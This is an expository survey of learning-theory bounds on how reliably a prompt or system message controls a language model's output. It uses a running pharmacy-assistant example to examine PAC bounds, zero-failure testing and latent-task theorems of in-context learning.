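# Can learning theory bound what a prompt or system message makes a language model do?

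## What is being bounded, and the ideas the bounds use

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to respond. In a commercial product, the prompt usually starts with a system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by what the user types. Developers sometimes add worked examples. The prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. When a model adapts to a task using only the instructions or examples in its prompt, researchers call this in-context learning.

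Developers use system messages to set rules for a language model, and they want to know how far they can rely on those messages. Learning theory, the mathematics that relates performance on a sample to performance in general, is an obvious place to look for a guarantee. The theory is still young in this area, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models work, lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the open challenges. A more basic problem is that published bounds concern several different quantities, and a reader who confuses them will believe in a guarantee that nobody proved.

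### A pharmacy assistant

Suppose an online pharmacy runs an assistant on a general-purpose language model. Customers ask about opening hours, side effects, and whether two medicines can be taken together. The system message includes the rule "Never state a dose for a child", and the assistant should refer a parent who asks for one to a pharmacist. About one in a hundred customer messages asks for a child's dose.

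A violation is a response that states such a dose, and the judge is whoever or whatever decides which responses do. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), the judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any bound on violations is therefore a bound on the responses the judge flags, and doses the judge misses are not counted.

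### Instructions and examples

A developer can give a model the same task as an instruction or as a set of examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares the instruction to map a country to its capital with a short list of pairs: Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, France and Paris. With either prompt, a model given Egypt should answer Cairo.

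With examples, though, the model has to infer the rule, and often more than one rule fits. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, point out that Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", so the model could continue the USA with Washington or New York. Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul would favour "largest city". The pharmacy would have the same problem if it replaced its rule with sample exchanges. Three exchanges in which a parent asks about a toddler and gets a referral would fit "no doses for children", but also "no doses for under-fives" and "no doses for anyone but the person typing".

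An instruction states a rule but leaves open what its words cover, such as whether a seventeen-year-old is a child or whether correcting a parent's arithmetic counts as stating a dose. More data does not settle such questions. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) separates the error that shrinks as data accumulate from the error that remains because the prompt lacks the needed information. In one of its examples, patients report their pain on a ten-point scale. Two patients in different states can give the same number, and a system that sees only the number has to treat them alike.

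The two forms also differ in how evidence builds up. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, model a prompt as evidence about which task, out of a finite set, produced it. The odds of the intended task against a rival are then a product:

odds after the prompt = odds before × (factor from the instruction) × (factor from example 1) × … × (factor from example N)

Each factor is the probability of a piece of text under the intended task divided by its probability under the rival task. If a typical example is twice as likely under the intended task, ten examples multiply the odds by about a thousand. The instruction contributes only one factor, and copying it into the prompt ten times adds nothing in this model because the copies are not independent observations.

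Experiments give some evidence that language models handle examples and instructions differently. Davidson and colleagues looked for the attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, that do most to make a model perform a task. They compared the top 20 heads for examples with the top 20 for instructions. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama models of 3 billion parameters and four in those of 8 billion. These are small models, and a top-20 list is a crude measure, but the overlap is low enough to doubt that a theorem about examples also applies to instructions. Most of the theory is nevertheless about examples. Tong and colleagues observe that theorists typically leave the instruction out or absorb it into a fixed format. A theorem whose error falls as examples accumulate is of little use to a pharmacy whose prompt contains a one-sentence rule and no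 examples.

### Three sources of chance

The developer uses a sample of customer messages to choose among drafts of the system message or to test the final one, and a different sample would have given a different result. Customers then send their own messages, some of which are much more likely than others to lead the model to give a dose. The model can also give different answers to the same message, because software picks its tokens at random.

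Luck in the sample is most misleading when the developer uses the sample to choose between drafts. Suppose a developer tests twenty drafts on 50 fresh messages each, and every draft has a true violation rate of 5%. Any one draft has about an 8% chance of producing no violations, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the twenty will produce none. If one does, the developer will ship it.

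Variation among inputs and variation in the model's own sampling are easier to confuse. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test result into data variance, which comes from differences between the questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model's different answers to one question. In the pharmacy example, two assistants can have the same average violation rate but different kinds of variance. A "uniform" assistant states a child's dose with probability one in a thousand, whatever the message. A "brittle" assistant always states one on one message in a thousand and never on the rest. Both have a violation rate of 0.1% and the same total variance, but it is all prediction variance for the uniform assistant and all data variance for the brittle one.

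Testing with fresh messages and one response to each cannot reveal the difference between these assistants, but customers can notice it if they share a phrasing that works, for instance on a parents' forum, and others reuse it.

The split also shows what goes wrong when a tester uses too few messages. If the tester draws 100 responses to each of 30 messages, 3,000 in all, the uniform assistant would show about three violations. The brittle one would show none with 97% probability, because its bad messages would most likely be missing from the 30. As Wang notes, averaging over repeated answers reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise.

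At the other extreme, Nazeri and colleagues hold the entire prompt fixed, including the user's message, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. The results still depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how far the model strays from the most likely tokens. In their worked case, they sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

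### Four quantities that papers bound

| Quantity | For the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|
| Error on a task shown by examples | How often the model's likeliest answer is wrong, after a prompt made of labelled customer messages |
| Gap between a prompt's measured and true error | The difference between the violation rate of a system message on the developer's sample and its rate over all customer messages |
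| Violation rate of a fixed prompt | The probability that a response states a child's dose, with the system message fixed and customers writing as they usually do |
| Worst case over all prompts | The highest probability of a stated dose that any text, however strange, can bring about |

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, bound a model's error on a task shown by examples. Their prompt is a string of inputs with correct labels, each pair drawn independently from the task, and they assume that pretraining text comes from a weighted collection of such tasks. They count an error whenever the label the model rates most likely is wrong. This error differs from a violation rate in two ways. First, it averages over all inputs. Only one message in a hundred asks for a child's dose, so an assistant that states the dose every time a parent asks can still have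 an error of just 1%. Second, it depends only on the most likely answer. If the model gives the referral a probability of 51% and the dose 49%, this counts as correct, but a parent who gets a sampled response has a 49% chance of reading a dose.

The gap between the measured rate and the true rate determines how far a developer can trust the measurement. Learning theorists call the average loss over the whole distribution of cases the population risk and the average over the sampled cases the empirical risk. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, ask when the two stay close for a prompt optimised on the sample. A small gap guarantees a low true rate only if the measured rate is also low. If a system message has a measured violation rate of 30% and a guaranteed gap of at most one percentage point, its true rate could be as high as 31%.

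A bound on the worst case also bounds the violation rate, but not the reverse. If somebody proved that no text could push the probability of a dose above 0.1%, the violation rate would be at most 0.1% for any mix of customers. The brittle assistant, however, has a violation rate of 0.1% and a worst case of 100%. Proving that a disastrous message exists also doesn't establish how often anybody sends it.

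### PAC guarantees and the price of choosing

Most of these bounds are "probably approximately correct", or PAC, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the error is at most ε. The chance of drawing a sample for which the bound fails is at most δ, and ε is the error that may remain when the bound holds. People confuse the two. A confidence of 95% means that the procedure would produce a true bound on at least 95% of the samples a developer might have drawn, not that 95% of conversations are safe.

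The calculations below also assume independent sampling. Each case must come from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use, and no case may influence another. A tester who writes ten questions about ibuprofen and has a program reword them into 3,000 has far fewer than 3,000 independent cases. The assumption is also problematic for training data, since Gan and colleagues describe web-scale text as heterogeneous and not independent.

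Back to the developer with several drafts. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of all prompts that the developer might have ended up choosing. For one prompt, fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its true error exceeds its measured error by more than ε on n independent cases: that chance is at most exp(−2nε²). With |H| prompts, the chance that at least one of them misleads the developer by more than ε is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H| · exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every prompt in the class at once,

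true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(|H|/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 3.9 percentage points for a single prompt fixed beforehand and 5.5 points for twenty drafts. Choosing among a handful of candidates therefore loosens the bound only slightly, provided H includes every candidate considered. If H instead contains every possible prompt of 50 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000, it has 50,000⁵⁰ members, the logarithm of which is about 541, and the term grows to 52 points. The theorem then can't rule out a true violation rate of 52% for a system message that showed no violations in a thousand tests.

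Fifty tokens is only a short paragraph, and at 200 tokens the same calculation gives 104 points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, searched for text prompts that make CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, sort photographs into categories. With 20 photographs per category from the CIFAR-10 collection, the finite-class bound on the error was 167.5%, while the prompts' actual error on new photographs was 13.8%. With a much larger sample, the bound on a similar search fell to 12.8%, against an actual error of 2.8%, so a bound on prompts need not be vacuous if there is enough data for the size of the class of prompts. Akinwande and colleagues also note that they cannot check the assumption that CLIP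 did not train on the photographs used to choose the prompt, because its training data are not public.

Nearly all of the 50,000⁵⁰ prompts the bound covers are gibberish that no developer would consider. The bound still treats a natural English sentence and a random string as equally likely choices. PAC-Bayes bounds instead use a prior over prompts, fixed in advance, and apply a smaller penalty to prompts the prior makes more likely. A developer can also avoid bounding the whole class by choosing one system message and then testing it on messages that weren't used to write it.

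### What a clean test shows

Suppose the pharmacy does that, and in n independent tests the judge flags nothing. If the true violation rate is p, a run that clean has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a developer cannot rule out at confidence 1 − δ is the one for which this probability equals δ:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is close to ln(1/δ)/n when n is large

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same limit for small drug trials. In their example, if seven patients are treated and none loses hearing, we can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. They warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the upper limit is 3/n, known as the "rule of 3". According to *Exploring the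 scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use this rule, as regulators require, when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect.

With n = 3,000, the limit for the pharmacy is 0.1%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give 2.2% for the same tests. Nazeri and colleagues divide δ between an upper and a lower limit, so their version of the formula gives 0.12%. No hypothesis class appears in the formula because the developer finished choosing the system message before the test began. If the developer rewrites the system message after a failure and runs the same 3,000 messages again, the guarantee no longer holds.

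Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the number of conversations. Over a million conversations, each taken as one message and one response, that limit allows 1,000 responses that state a dose. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the pharmacy would need about three million tests, none of which produced a dose.

The figure also averages over customers who never mention a child. If the 3,000 test messages match ordinary traffic, only about 30 ask for a child's dose, and 30 clean responses give a limit of 9.5% on the violation rate among the parents who ask. The pharmacy would do better to use all 3,000 tests for such questions. A clean run would then give a limit of 0.1% for those parents. If they remain one customer in a hundred and the model never gives a dose to anyone else, the limit across all customers would be about ten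 violations in a million conversations.

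## Proofs that a prompt identifies a task learned in pretraining

A clean test covers one system message and one mix of customers. A theorem about how language models use prompts could in principle cover system messages that nobody has tested. The best-known theorems of this kind assume that every piece of text used in pretraining came from one of many unobserved sources, such as encyclopaedia biographies, drug leaflets or parents' forums. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. To predict well, the model has to infer from the preceding text which source probably produced it, so the examples in a prompt are further evidence about the source. Each source is called a latent task, and the weighted collection of all of them is called the pretraining mixture.

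### Infinitely many examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the first proofs based on this assumption. Its running example is a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, one per line, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the continuation. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a jump from "German" to another person's name is unlikely in the training text. The proof gives conditions under which the examples reveal the right source despite these unlikely jumps.

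In the proof, each latent task is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. Xie and colleagues also assume that the language model has learned the mixture exactly. Its prediction is then a weighted average over tasks:

P(output | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

If the last factor approaches 1 for the right task, the other tasks drop out of the average. Whether that happens depends on how much the tasks differ, and the usual measure is the KL divergence. For a right and a wrong task, it is the average, over text that the right task produces, of

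ln( P(text | right task) / P(text | wrong task) )

The KL divergence here is in nats, and a difference of one nat means that a typical text is about 2.7 times as likely under the right task as under the wrong one. Each example in the prompt adds evidence against the wrong task, and each unlikely join between examples can take some away. Xie and colleagues call the right task distinguishable if, for every wrong task, the KL divergence of one example exceeds the allowance for the joins. They prove that the model's most likely answer then becomes the right task's most likely answer as the number of examples goes to infinity.

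The theorem gives no error rate for any finite number of examples. For tasks that are too similar to tell apart, Xie and colleagues prove a weaker result, which also holds only as the number of examples goes to infinity. Under further conditions, the excess error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example, because such tasks mostly give the same answers.

The theory was tested by training small networks on GINC, an artificial dataset of about ten million tokens from five tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one task, or when the prompts came from five tasks that the training text did not contain. Other results are harder to explain with a theory of exact predictors. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer (the design behind current language models) and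 an LSTM (an older design) predicted text about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer answered 81% of prompts correctly and the LSTM 96%. Reordering the same four examples also changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### A finite number of examples

Wies and colleagues replaced the limit with a finite number of examples. In their setting, a task produces strings of T tokens, where the last token is the label and the rest are the input. The prompt contains k examples separated by line breaks. They compare the model's error with the Bayes error rate, the error of an ideal predictor that knows the task.

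They call a class of tasks in-context learnable if some pretraining algorithm and two thresholds exist, one for the number of pretraining examples and one for the number of examples in the prompt. Both thresholds may depend on ε and δ. Once both numbers exceed their thresholds, the following must hold for every task in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

error of the model with this prompt − Bayes error rate ≤ ε

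The same model must meet this standard on every task without any change to its weights. The class is efficiently learnable if the thresholds grow only polynomially in ln(1/ε), ln(1/δ) and the logarithm of the number of tasks.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Pretraining is accurate. With enough data, the model's probability for every next token, after every possible string of earlier tokens, is within a chosen error of the mixture's true probability.
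2. Passages on either side of a line break are nearly independent within a task. For some constant c1 between 0 and 1, every task and every pair of strings s1 and s2 satisfy c1 ≤ P(s1, break) · P(s2) / P(s1, break, s2) ≤ 1/c1.
3. No token is ever impossible. Every task gives every token a probability above some c2 > 0, whatever came before.
4. No task is too rare. Every task has a share of at least c3 > 0 in the mixture.

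Wies and colleagues call these assumptions mild. They argue that two consecutive paragraphs should not depend strongly on each other once the task is known. The prompt still matters under near-independence within each task, because it can change the weights of the tasks. Without a minimum token probability, one unusual join could give the whole prompt zero probability under the right task, making the model's prediction meaningless. The right task also needs a minimum share, because otherwise it could be so rare that recognising it would be almost impossible. Their result also covers any mixture, whereas Xie and colleagues needed hidden Markov models, and it tolerates imperfect pretraining.

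These are good reasons to want three positive constants, but the theorem needs c1 and c2 to be large enough for its other conditions to hold.

### How the proof works

The central lemma concerns a wrong task's share of the credit for the prompt. If the prompt has enough examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(prompt | wrong task) / P(prompt | right task) < exp( −(k/2) · [ KL − 8 ln(1/(c1c2)) ] )

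Here KL is the divergence between the two tasks for one example. If the bracket is positive, the wrong task's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The same mechanism could also shrink the weight of a well-behaved task toward zero, and proofs about worst-case prompts use mixtures in this way.

The 8 comes from two allowances. For each example and each of the two tasks, the proof allows ln(1/c1) for imperfect independence, ln(1/c2) for the artificial line break and another ln(1/c2) for a label that may have been changed. Wies and colleagues round the total up to 4 ln(1/(c1c2)). They also count on only half the KL divergence, in case the draw of examples is unlucky, so the full divergence has to cover twice that total, or 8 ln(1/(c1c2)).

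After the wrong tasks have lost their weight, the right answer must still be the most probable. Wies and colleagues define its margin over another answer as the difference between the two answers' probabilities under the right task. With enough examples, the right answer keeps a lead of at least half the margin, less 1 − c1² to allow for the remaining dependence between the prompt and the new question. The main theorem therefore requires every margin to be at least 4(1 − c1²), so that at least a quarter of it remains. Pretraining errors can change the answer only where the margin is small compared with those errors, and a wrong choice there adds little to the excess error.

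The main theorem also requires a minimum KL divergence between tasks, but its statement gives this as ln(1/(c1c2)), without the 8. That can't be right as it stands, because the proof relies on the lemma, which needs the 8. The mismatch is in Wies and colleagues' first version, from March 2023, and in the version published at NeurIPS. The published version's definition of efficient learning also requires the amount of pretraining data to grow polynomially in ln(1/ε), but the first assumption gives only a polynomial in 1/ε. This second error matters less because it doesn't affect the number of examples in the prompt.

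### What c1 implies

A margin is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. The condition that every margin be at least 4(1 − c1²) then forces c1 to be at least √0.75, or 0.866. Smaller margins force it higher:

| Smallest margin in the task | Smallest allowed c1 | Most that one passage may change the next one's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 0.866 | 0.144 nats |
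| 50 points | 0.935 | 0.067 nats |
| 10 points | 0.987 | 0.013 nats |
| 2 points | 0.9975 | 0.0025 nats |

Even the first row allows a passage to raise the probability of the next by at most about 15%, or 0.14 nats. Real paragraphs depend on each other far more than that. For example, a paragraph about a patient named Okonkwo might raise the probability that the next paragraph opens with that name from one in a million to one in ten. That is a change of 11.5 nats, about eighty times the limit. The second assumption covers every pair of strings, so one such pair violates it.

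A defender could split the tasks more finely, making "notes about Okonkwo" its own latent task. The name would then be expected, and the paragraphs might be nearly independent. But the mixture would contain a task for every patient, each with a tiny share, and different patients' notes would differ in only a few words. Splitting tasks therefore improves c1 but worsens c3 and the KL divergence.

The limit on c1 restricts how much a system message can change a reply. If the pharmacy's rule comes before a line break and the customer's question after it, then within any one latent task the rule can multiply the probability of a given reply only by a factor between c1² and 1/c1². At c1 = 0.866, that range is 0.75 to 1.33. If the model would answer a parent's question with a dose 40% of the time under one task, no system message could lower that below 30% within the task. The rule can do more only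 by shifting weight to a different task whose source already withheld doses. The theory therefore describes a system message as selecting behaviour that already exists in the training text, and it barely allows for a model that reads a new rule and applies it.

### What c2 and c3 imply

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probabilities add up to 1 and each has to exceed c2, so c2 is below 1/50,000 and ln(1/c2) is above 10.8. The lemma's condition then requires any wrong task to differ from the right one by more than about 87 nats per example. The main theorem's condition doesn't have the factor of 8, but it still requires about 11 nats.

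That is a large difference for one example. If the tasks differ by an average of one nat per token, an example needs at least 87 tokens to reach the threshold. The threshold grows as c2 shrinks, and c2 has to hold for every token in every context, however unlikely. If some task gives some token a probability of one in ten billion, the threshold rises to 184 nats.

Each token can contribute at most ln(1/c2) to the KL divergence, and the lemma requires more than eight times that amount. An example must therefore have at least nine tokens, whatever the size of the vocabulary, so a pair such as Japan and Tokyo is too short.

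The number of examples is a problem too. The proof requires k to be larger than

16 T² · ln(1/δ) · ln²(1/c2) / KL²

For examples of 100 tokens, tasks that differ by 100 nats, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 5,600 examples, or 560,000 tokens of prompt. Developers who include examples in their prompts often use only a few.

These figures reflect the proof technique. A sharper proof could probably require less, since this one makes the same allowance for a line break, which is a common token, as for the rarest token. Models evidently do learn from short examples, and there is some support for the mechanism. Tong and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models eight examples that paired countries with sports. The larger model's accuracy was 20% when the sports fitted several rules and 60% when they were distinctive national sports that pointed to one rule. The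 smaller model's accuracy rose from 16% to 56%. Examples that separate rival tasks clearly help, as the theory predicts, but the theorem gives developers no guarantee because its conditions don't hold.

The minimum share c3 is the constant that matters least when calculating the number of examples, because only its logarithm affects the result. But shares add up to 1, so it limits the mixture to at most 1/c3 tasks. A task absent from the mixture has zero share, and in the model of Tong and colleagues it keeps zero weight after every prompt, however many examples the prompt contains. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also assumes a finite, fixed number of task families and leaves removing that limit to future work.

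### Whether pretraining is accurate enough

The first assumption is the hardest to check. It limits the model's largest error over all possible strings, including gibberish that no one has written, while training lowers the average error on text that occurs in the data. This difference matters because the proof applies the model to prompts that are, by design, unlike the pretraining text.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that earlier proofs assume near-perfect pretraining, which is difficult to verify. They derive an error bound for a transformer instead. For a vocabulary of size V, documents of at most n tokens and N documents, the main term is of the order of

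V^(n+2) / (N·n)^(1/4)

for a network whose width is of the order of V^(n+1). With V = 50,000 and documents of only ten tokens, and with the unknown constants set to 1, this term falls below 1 after about 10^225 training tokens. The network would be about 10^52 units wide. Jiao and colleagues have made the assumption explicit and derived it from something more basic, which is an improvement in logic. But for any real model the resulting bound is vacuous.

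Wies and colleagues assume that the pretraining text is exactly a mixture of the tasks that users will later want. In the published version of their paper, they acknowledge that this scenario is idealised because real training data is noisy and imperfect.

### Rare differences between tasks

Even if all these numbers were better, the theorem would not cover the cases that matter most for safety, because KL divergence is an average over examples.

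Take two ways of answering the pharmacy's customers. They are identical except on one question in 10,000, where one source refers the parent to a pharmacist and the other states a dose. On that question, their replies differ by 100 nats, so a single such exchange would settle the matter beyond any doubt. Yet the KL divergence between the two tasks is

(1/10,000) × 100 = 0.01 nats per example

The lemma requires more than 87. In the theorem's setting, a label is a single token, which can contribute at most ln(1/c2) to the divergence. Both versions of the condition require more than that, so the theorem can never separate two tasks with the same inputs and different labels, even if they disagree on every question. The main theorem also requires the minimum divergence for every pair of tasks in the class, so one close pair makes it inapplicable.

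The prompt usually lacks the evidence needed to tell the two sources apart, so a better proof wouldn't fully solve this. A hundred exchanges drawn at random have about a 1% chance of including the question on which the sources differ. For a 95% chance, the prompt would need about 30,000 exchanges.

Mistaking one source for the other hardly affects a model's average accuracy, because it adds at most one error in 10,000 questions. This is why Xie and colleagues could tolerate tasks that are hard to distinguish. But in a million conversations, up to a hundred parents would read a dose, in replies that the pharmacy wrote its system message to prevent.

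The developer could deliberately put the rare question into the prompt. That is sensible in practice, but the theorem requires the examples to be a random sample from the task, and they would no longer be one. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) extends guarantees to selected examples, but it still assumes that they are chosen from a pool of independent cases. The paper calls this its strongest assumption, because scraped collections contain near-duplicates and documents that depend on each other.

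### Why flipped labels make no difference

The lemma still holds when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, so a prompt whose examples have wrong answers identifies the same task as one with correct answers.

The reason is that the allowances described above already cover a replaced label, which changes an example's probability under any task by a factor between c2 and 1/c2. The proof sets aside ln(1/c2) per example and task for this change. The divergence between any two tasks must exceed 8 ln(1/c2), and the label can contribute at most ln(1/c2), so more than seven-eighths of the divergence must come from the inputs. The model can therefore identify the task from the inputs alone, and it then answers as that task's source would have.

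The proof doesn't require the flips to be random, either. It covers any replacement of any label, including one that a developer makes deliberately and consistently. Suppose the pretraining text contained a children's dosing guide written as questions and answers, and the pharmacy fills its prompt with questions in the same style, labeling every one "refer". If the theorem's conditions held, each further example would make it more certain that the text came from the guide, and the guide answers the next question with a dose. The theorem would therefore guarantee that the model gives a dose instead of following the developer's labels.

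The theorem guarantees that the model reproduces a source from its pretraining text, which helps the developer only if that source did what the developer wants. The theorem therefore can't support a claim that a model obeys its prompt.

Wies and colleagues present the clause as a strength. They conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it", and they cite experiments in which random labels barely affected performance. A footnote in the published version adds that labels should matter when they are the main difference between the tasks. This is plausible for real models, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, because its condition requires labels to account for less than an eighth of the difference. They also cite evidence that models can learn tasks absent from pretraining from a prompt, and they leave open whether their results extend to such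 tasks.

### New combinations, and prompts without examples

Theorists have kept using the framework. *SkillGen* (2025), on agents that make a sequence of decisions, reuses both the mixture and the lemma. Other theorists have tried to fix the framework's weakest parts.

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, object to the idea of an unstructured list of tasks. Language is compositional, they argue, and people constantly combine familiar operations in new ways. They model text as the output of a grammar and measure a task by its description length, the number of steps the grammar needs to express it. "Name the capital" takes two steps in their illustration. Their theorem considers a series of prompts with a growing number of examples, up to n, and bounds the total number of wrong answers by a constant times

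(extra length needed to repeat an operation n times) + (description length of the task)

If the first term grows more slowly than n, the average error goes to zero. A task does not need its own entry in the mixture if the grammar can express it briefly.

The theorem assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited data and capacity, and its constant depends on the grammar, so nobody can calculate the bound for a real model. The bound also permits more mistakes before the model settles on a rule with an exception, because "answer questions about doses, except for children" takes longer to describe than "answer questions about doses".

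All the results so far need examples, and the pharmacy's prompt has none. The bound of Tong and colleagues does include an instruction, in the form

error ≤ β · exp(−αN) + (error of the actual model relative to the ideal one)

for N examples, where α depends on the rival task that is hardest to rule out. But it holds only once N is sufficiently large, and the instruction affects only β. With N = 0, it promises nothing.

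Jiao and colleagues do have a theorem for prompts without examples. They define the ambiguity of a prompt as 1 minus the probability of its likeliest latent task. "Albert Einstein was" is ambiguous because "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all reasonable continuations that belong to different tasks. Their theorem states that the model's probability for a response differs from the likeliest task's probability by at most

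pretraining error + ambiguity

This bound is the most relevant of the group to a system message, and it is simple enough to try on an example. If we ignore the pretraining error and assume that the most likely task given the pharmacy's prompt never states a child's dose, an ambiguity of 1% means the model may still state one in up to 1% of its replies. To match the limit of 0.1% that 3,000 tests without a failure would give, the developer would have to show that the ambiguity is at most 0.1%. No one can measure the ambiguity, because the tasks and their shares in the mixture are unobserved. The most likely task may also differ from the one the developer intended, in which case a prompt with no ambiguity would reliably produce the wrong behaviour.

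## Error bounds for in-context learning when the task or inputs change

Nobody can observe the latent tasks behind web text, so many theorists study small transformers trained only on sequences of example inputs and outputs, each sequence ending with a new input. They choose the distribution of tasks themselves, so they know it exactly and can prove how large the error is on prompts from that distribution and how much it grows on prompts from another one. Most of this work is about regression, in which a hidden function turns a list of numbers into one number, and the error is the squared difference between the model's answer and the right one.

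### What pretraining can and cannot remove

In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki generate each prompt by picking a type of task from a finite list (linear functions, say), then a function of that type, and then a series of inputs with noisy outputs. They compare the trained model with an ideal Bayesian predictor, which knows the mixture and averages over its functions as in the proof by Xie and colleagues. The model's risk then splits exactly into two parts:

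risk = average of (model's answer − ideal answer)² + average variance that the prompt leaves open

The first part is called the Bayes Gap and the second the Posterior Variance. Suppose that after some prompt two functions are equally likely, and one gives 4 and the other 6. The ideal predictor answers 5 and has a squared error of 1 whichever function is right. A model that answers 5.5 has an expected squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 is the Bayes Gap and 1 is the Posterior Variance.

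More pretraining shrinks only the Bayes Gap. For N pretraining prompts of p examples each, the bound on it is of the order of

(pN)^(−2α/(d + 2α)) + 1/N

if we ignore logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input dimensions plus one, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the ideal answer changes with the prompt. With α = 1 and d = 10, halving the first term takes 64 times as much data. With d = 1,000, a modest size for a numerical representation of text, it takes about 10^151 times as much.

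The proof covers only a transformer that attends equally to every example. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. A curve of the predicted shape that combined p and N explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while N alone explained 3%. They treat this as support for the trend but not the exact exponents.

The Posterior Variance depends on the prompt, not on the model. Its bound is the error of the best possible method that already knows the type of task, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In the experiments, about three examples were enough to identify the type. Further examples then help in ordinary statistical ways, such as by averaging out noise. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) makes a similar distinction. More training tasks make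 it easier to find a good general procedure, but the model still gets information about a new function only from the examples in its prompt. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) concludes that after rich pretraining a short prompt can mainly serve to identify the task, though its theory does not model natural language directly.

Wakayama and Suzuki reason that language models train on so much text that only the Posterior Variance remains in practice. Their rate gives little support for this when the inputs have many dimensions. For a prompt without examples, such as the pharmacy's, the Posterior Variance would be the variance of the whole mixture, because this theory doesn't include instructions.

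Whether to refer a parent or state a dose is closer to a classification problem. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, bound the KL divergence between the true class probabilities, given the prompt, and the model's, with a cap on the influence of any one extreme ratio. They keep the number of examples per prompt fixed and let the number of pretraining tasks, T, grow. In the most favourable case they consider, the bound falls as

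T^(−2β/(2β + d))

again without logarithmic factors, where β measures smoothness. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate for every function in the class. The trouble is that d now counts every number in the prompt. With ten input features, two classes and four examples, d is 60, and for β = 2 halving the bound takes about 65,000 times as many tasks. With nine examples, d is 120, and it takes two billion times as many. Longer prompts thus weaken the guarantee. Wakayama and Suzuki avoid this because the order of independent examples carries no information, so their transformer can average the examples into a summary of fixed size.

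Here too, the KL divergence can be small even when the model sometimes commits violations. If the correct probability of stating a dose is zero and the model's is 1%, the divergence is only about 0.01 nats.

### Prompts from another distribution

So far, the test prompts have come from the training distribution. Theorists often measure departures from it by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a tenth of the prompts move by two units and the rest stay where they are, the distance is at most 0.2.

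Wakayama and Suzuki change the distribution of inputs and leave the tasks and the noise alone. They prove that the Bayes Gap then changes by at most

2(B₁ + B₂) × (L₁ + L₂) × (average Wasserstein distance between training and test prompts)

B₁ and B₂ are the largest outputs that the model and the true function can produce. L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the model's answer and the ideal answer can change as the prompt changes. The average is over prompts of different lengths.

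If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, the first factor is 4 and the Bayes Gap cannot exceed 4, so the bound is vacuous once the distance reaches 1/(L₁ + L₂). If a model's answer can change by 1 when the prompt moves by 0.01, a distance of 0.01 is enough to make the bound vacuous. This makes the bound less useful for system messages, because a useful model has to react sharply to small changes in wording. For example, "Never state a dose" and "Always state a dose" differ by one word, and a model that obeys whichever one it is given must have a large L₁ unless the numerical representation puts them far apart.

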